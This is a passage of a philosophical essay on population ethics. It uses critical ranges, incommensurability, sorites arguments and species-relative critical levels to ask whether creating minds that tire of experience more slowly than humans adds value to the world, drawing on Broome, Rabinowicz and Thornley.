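A critical range fits the phrase "error bars" better than a single level does, because it works similarly to the way a scientist treats a result as firm only if it holds across the error bars. The rest of the commenter's remark fits less well, because it goes straight from a worthwhile creature to a bad one, while here the two are more than thirty percentage points apart.

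The range should not represent ignorance, however. Suppose the composer thinks the one true critical level is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 150. On average, a being at 49 per cent adds 1.5 units and one at 51 per cent subtracts 1.5, so if she goes by expected value, she again has a single threshold of 125. The middle of the range is different only if creating a being there is neither better nor worse than not creating it, whatever else she might learn.

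Two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good. If making the being at 50 per cent were exactly as good as making nobody, making one at 49 per cent would be better than making nobody, because its life is better. But 49 per cent is also inside the range where neither option is better. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson treat the options in such cases as incommensurable, while Broome thinks it is indeterminate which is better. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends the view that they are on a par, a relation some philosophers recognize in addition to better, worse and equally good.

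Using a range of levels instead of a single level does not by itself avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. A being at 70 per cent has a life worth 95. A hundred such beings subtract 500 units if the level is 100 and 5,500 if it is 150. One being with a life worth −1 subtracts 101 units at the lower level and 151 at the higher. At every level in the range, it is therefore better to make the one unhappy being than the hundred others.

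The fun theorist could avoid this by extending the range down to zero, so that it ran from 0 to 150. Then no life worth living would make the world worse. But even a being that never tires has a life worth 50, so no amount of patience would make creation bad on these numbers. The commenter would have to give up half of the original claim and say only that beings stop being an improvement beyond a certain level of patience.

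Broome raised a further difficulty, which he called greediness. Suppose the range is 100 to 150 and the composer makes ten beings like her creation. As a result, existing people lose 240 units of well-being, more than a whole median human life is worth. If creating the beings is neutral and the loss is bad, the combination should be bad. But at a level of 100 the ten beings add 250 units, which outweighs the loss. The result is therefore better at a level of 100 and worse at 150, so it is not worse overall. Thornley and Broome find this troubling. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that the idea of a neutral range can survive Broome's objections. In ordinary life, though, people who thought a new being made the world no better would hardly accept it as compensation for their loss.

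Rabinowicz (2022), *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives*, also explores a version in which the range describes what a life is worth to its owner, so that a life is neutral for the world if and only if it is neutral for the one who lives it. No life that is good for its owner could then make the world worse, which removes the Sadistic Conclusion. But the composer would have to say that her creation's life was neither good nor bad for it, which is hard to believe of a being that enjoys most of its days and is glad to be alive.

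Anyone who claims that some lives cannot be compared must also explain why. Arrhenius doubted that someone who cared only about well-being could give a good reason, but he thought the idea quite plausible if other values mattered too. Fun theorists value both enjoyment and discovery. Thornley suggests that many goods and bads have no exact rate of exchange, as when a child may have jelly only after eating a hundred peas. Accepting the trade may be neither better nor worse than refusing it, and removing one pea need not change that.

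Suppose a slower-tiring being gets 20 more units of enjoyment over its life than the composer does, but makes 10 fewer discoveries. If a discovery is worth between 1 and 3 units, and nothing fixes the rate more exactly, the being's life is worth between 10 units more and 10 units less than hers, so neither life is better. If it makes only 6 fewer discoveries, its life is better than hers at every rate, and if it makes 21 fewer, its life is worse at every rate. The inexact rate explains why there is a band of cases in which neither life is better, though the band depends on what the being enjoys and learns, and only indirectly on how easily it gets bored.

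### A hundred small steps

Someone who finds all these boundaries implausible might argue that there are none. A being that tires as fast as the median human is worth creating. If a being is worth creating, so is an otherwise identical one that is one percentage point less easily bored. After a hundred such steps, the argument concludes that a being that never tires of anything is worth creating.

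Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains leaves no heap.

The argument works equally well in reverse. Suppose, as Yudkowsky might, that a being that never tires and replays one experience forever is not worth creating. If one percentage point of boredom never makes the difference, a being that tires very slightly is not worth creating either, and after a hundred such steps, neither is the median human. Anyone who thinks the two ends of the scale differ must therefore reject the principle that one point never makes a difference. A defender of the welfare view can keep the principle only by denying that it is bad to create the being that never tires, which was the point in dispute.

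The principle seems attractive partly because no single step makes much difference. In the example, each step loses only 1.5 units, but a hundred steps lose 150, which is three quarters of the value of a median human life.

This explains why the total change matters, but not why creation should turn bad at one particular step. A fun theorist who accepts a critical level has to say that it does, and Thornley shows how odd this can look. He imagines adding pain to a long, turbulent life, one hangnail's worth at a time. At some point a single hangnail takes the life from above the critical level to below it. Even one life without that hangnail is then better than any number of lives with it. Likewise, a single being at 49 per cent is better than a billion beings at 51 per cent, although each of the billion hears the sonata two more times.

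With a critical range, no single step leads from a good creation to a bad one. But creation stops being an improvement between 33 and 34 per cent, and starts to make things worse between 66 and 67. These thresholds are also sharp, and they lead to milder versions of the same problem. For example, one life worth 150.5 is not worse than a million lives worth 149 each, because if the critical level is 150, only the first adds value. Bossert and colleagues also show that two definitions philosophers had often treated as equivalent give different results for a life worth exactly 150. Under one definition, adding that life makes the world better, while under the other it makes the world neither better nor worse.

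The most natural reply is that "worth creating" is vague, as "heap" and "tall" are. Some philosophers think a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Others think people could make the word precise in many acceptable ways, and that nothing in how they use it favours one over the rest. On either account, there is an *x* such that a being at *x*% is worth creating and one at *x*+1% is not. On the second account, this is true because every acceptable way of making the phrase precise puts the line somewhere, though they don't all put it at the same number.

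The commenter may have had something like a vague boundary in mind, since the comment gave a letter instead of a number. A vague boundary would also explain why any particular figure seems absurd. Someone who says "there is a limit, but it isn't 50 per cent as opposed to 51" need not be confused. Unlike a critical range, a vague boundary has no definite middle zone, and it is unclear where the doubtful cases begin or end.

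### A worse life and a forbidden one

The numbers so far measure how good it is to create a being, which is a separate question from whether its maker may create it. A being's value can change by 1.5 units at a time, but creating it is either permissible or not. So if the composer may make a being at 0 per cent but not one at 100, creation must become wrong at some point as the percentage rises. That point need not be where the value added reaches zero.

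Laws often set exact limits on things that vary gradually. People are no less sensible the day before they reach voting age than the day after, but everyone benefits from a fixed age that can be checked. A society that made many artificial minds might forbid any that were more than 50 per cent less easily bored than humans. It could then be wrong to make one that was 51 per cent less easily bored, because the rule was reasonable and others were following it. Without such a rule, the maker would have no comparable reason to stop at 50 per cent.

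Suppose a couple's child would probably have a life worth 120, perhaps because of a mild illness. With a critical level of 125, having the child makes the world worse by 5 units, yet few people would say the couple must not have the child. If people may have children for their own reasons even when the total falls slightly, perhaps the composer may likewise create a being at 51 or 55 per cent. Creating a being at 10 per cent adds 60 units, but it may still be wrong if the purpose is to lock the being in an archive.

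A maker who treats every choice inside a critical range as free can go wrong over several choices. Such choices can seem free because, as Thornley reports, Rabinowicz holds that two lives are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose the composer plans to make a being at 34 per cent, with a life worth 149, then drops the plan, which makes things neither better nor worse. A week later she decides to make a being at 66 per cent, with a life worth 101, which is also neither better nor worse than making nobody. The result is worse than the one she first planned, even though she never chose something worse than the alternative she was considering at the time. To avoid this, she would have to remember what she had turned down.

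Permission may also depend on how precisely she can work. If she aims for 49 per cent but could miss by up to five points either way, with every result equally likely, the being has a 40 per cent chance of ending up above 50 per cent, where its contribution is negative. Its expected contribution is still 1.5 units because the errors balance out. A cautious maker might leave a wider margin, but she would have little reason to near the critical level, where the worst result, a being at 54 per cent, subtracts only 6 units.

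### People near the edge

Humans already differ in how quickly they tire of experience, so a limit stated as a distance from the median applies to some of them as well. Suppose people's positions on the scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. About 0.6 per cent of people would then be more than 50 per cent less easily bored than the median. In a population of eight billion, the limit would imply that the births of some 50 million people made the world worse. With the critical range, the number would fall to about three and a half million, which is still a great many people.

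The fun theorist can soften the conclusion a little. A critical level applies only to adding lives, and once someone exists, whatever happens to her counts in full. If a woman at 51 per cent died young, with a life worth 60 instead of 123.5, the world would be worse by the full 63.5 units. The view therefore doesn't imply that her interests matter less than other people's. But it would still have been better, other things being equal, if her parents had stayed childless.

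A more promising reply is that the formula does not describe such people, because someone who tires very slowly may have an excellent life for other reasons. But the same is true of designed beings, so a fixed limit on boredom would be at most a rough guide to which of them to create.

The fun theorist could instead hold made beings to a higher standard than humans. If the critical level were 50 for humans and 125 for made beings, a woman at 51 per cent would add 73.5 units to the world, while a made being with the same mind and life would subtract 1.5.

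According to Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed critical levels that vary in this way, with a higher level for humans than for mice or fish because humans can care about their past and future. Cato and Ishida object that a biological difference alone cannot establish a moral one, so they think the proposal also needs a moral premise, perhaps that it is valuable for a being to exercise its characteristic capacities. Even with that premise, the level would depend on what a being can do. The composer's creation can do nearly everything she can, so its critical level should be the same as a human's or very close to it. If its slower tiring did count as a lack of capacity, its level should be lower, as the mouse's is, and creating it would be easier to justify.

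The limit could also be wide enough to include every human who has ever lived. No parents would then be judged wrong for having an unusually patient child, but *x* would depend on how patient the most patient person in history happened to be, which seems even more arbitrary than the median.

If a couple learned from a genetic test that their child would be 51 per cent less easily bored than the median, few people would advise them against having the child for that reason alone. Most would ask whether the child was likely to be happy, make friends and take an interest in things, and they could ask the same about the composer's creation.
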